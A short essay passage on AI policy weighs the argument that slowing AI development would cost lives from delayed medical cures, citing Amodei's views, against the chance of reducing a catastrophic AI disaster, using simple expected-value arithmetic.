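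A stronger argument against a slowdown is that people would die waiting for cures that AI could have brought sooner. Much of this argument comes from Amodei, who believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and whose own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a six-month delay could lead to millions of deaths. Even if 10 million people died because of the delay, it would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of a disaster that killed all 8 billion people by more than one in 800. Someone who thinks that advanced AI carries a 10% risk of such a disaster will easily believe that six months of safety work could do that, but someone who thinks the risk is one in 10,000 will conclude that even a perfectly enforced slowdown would do more harm than good.
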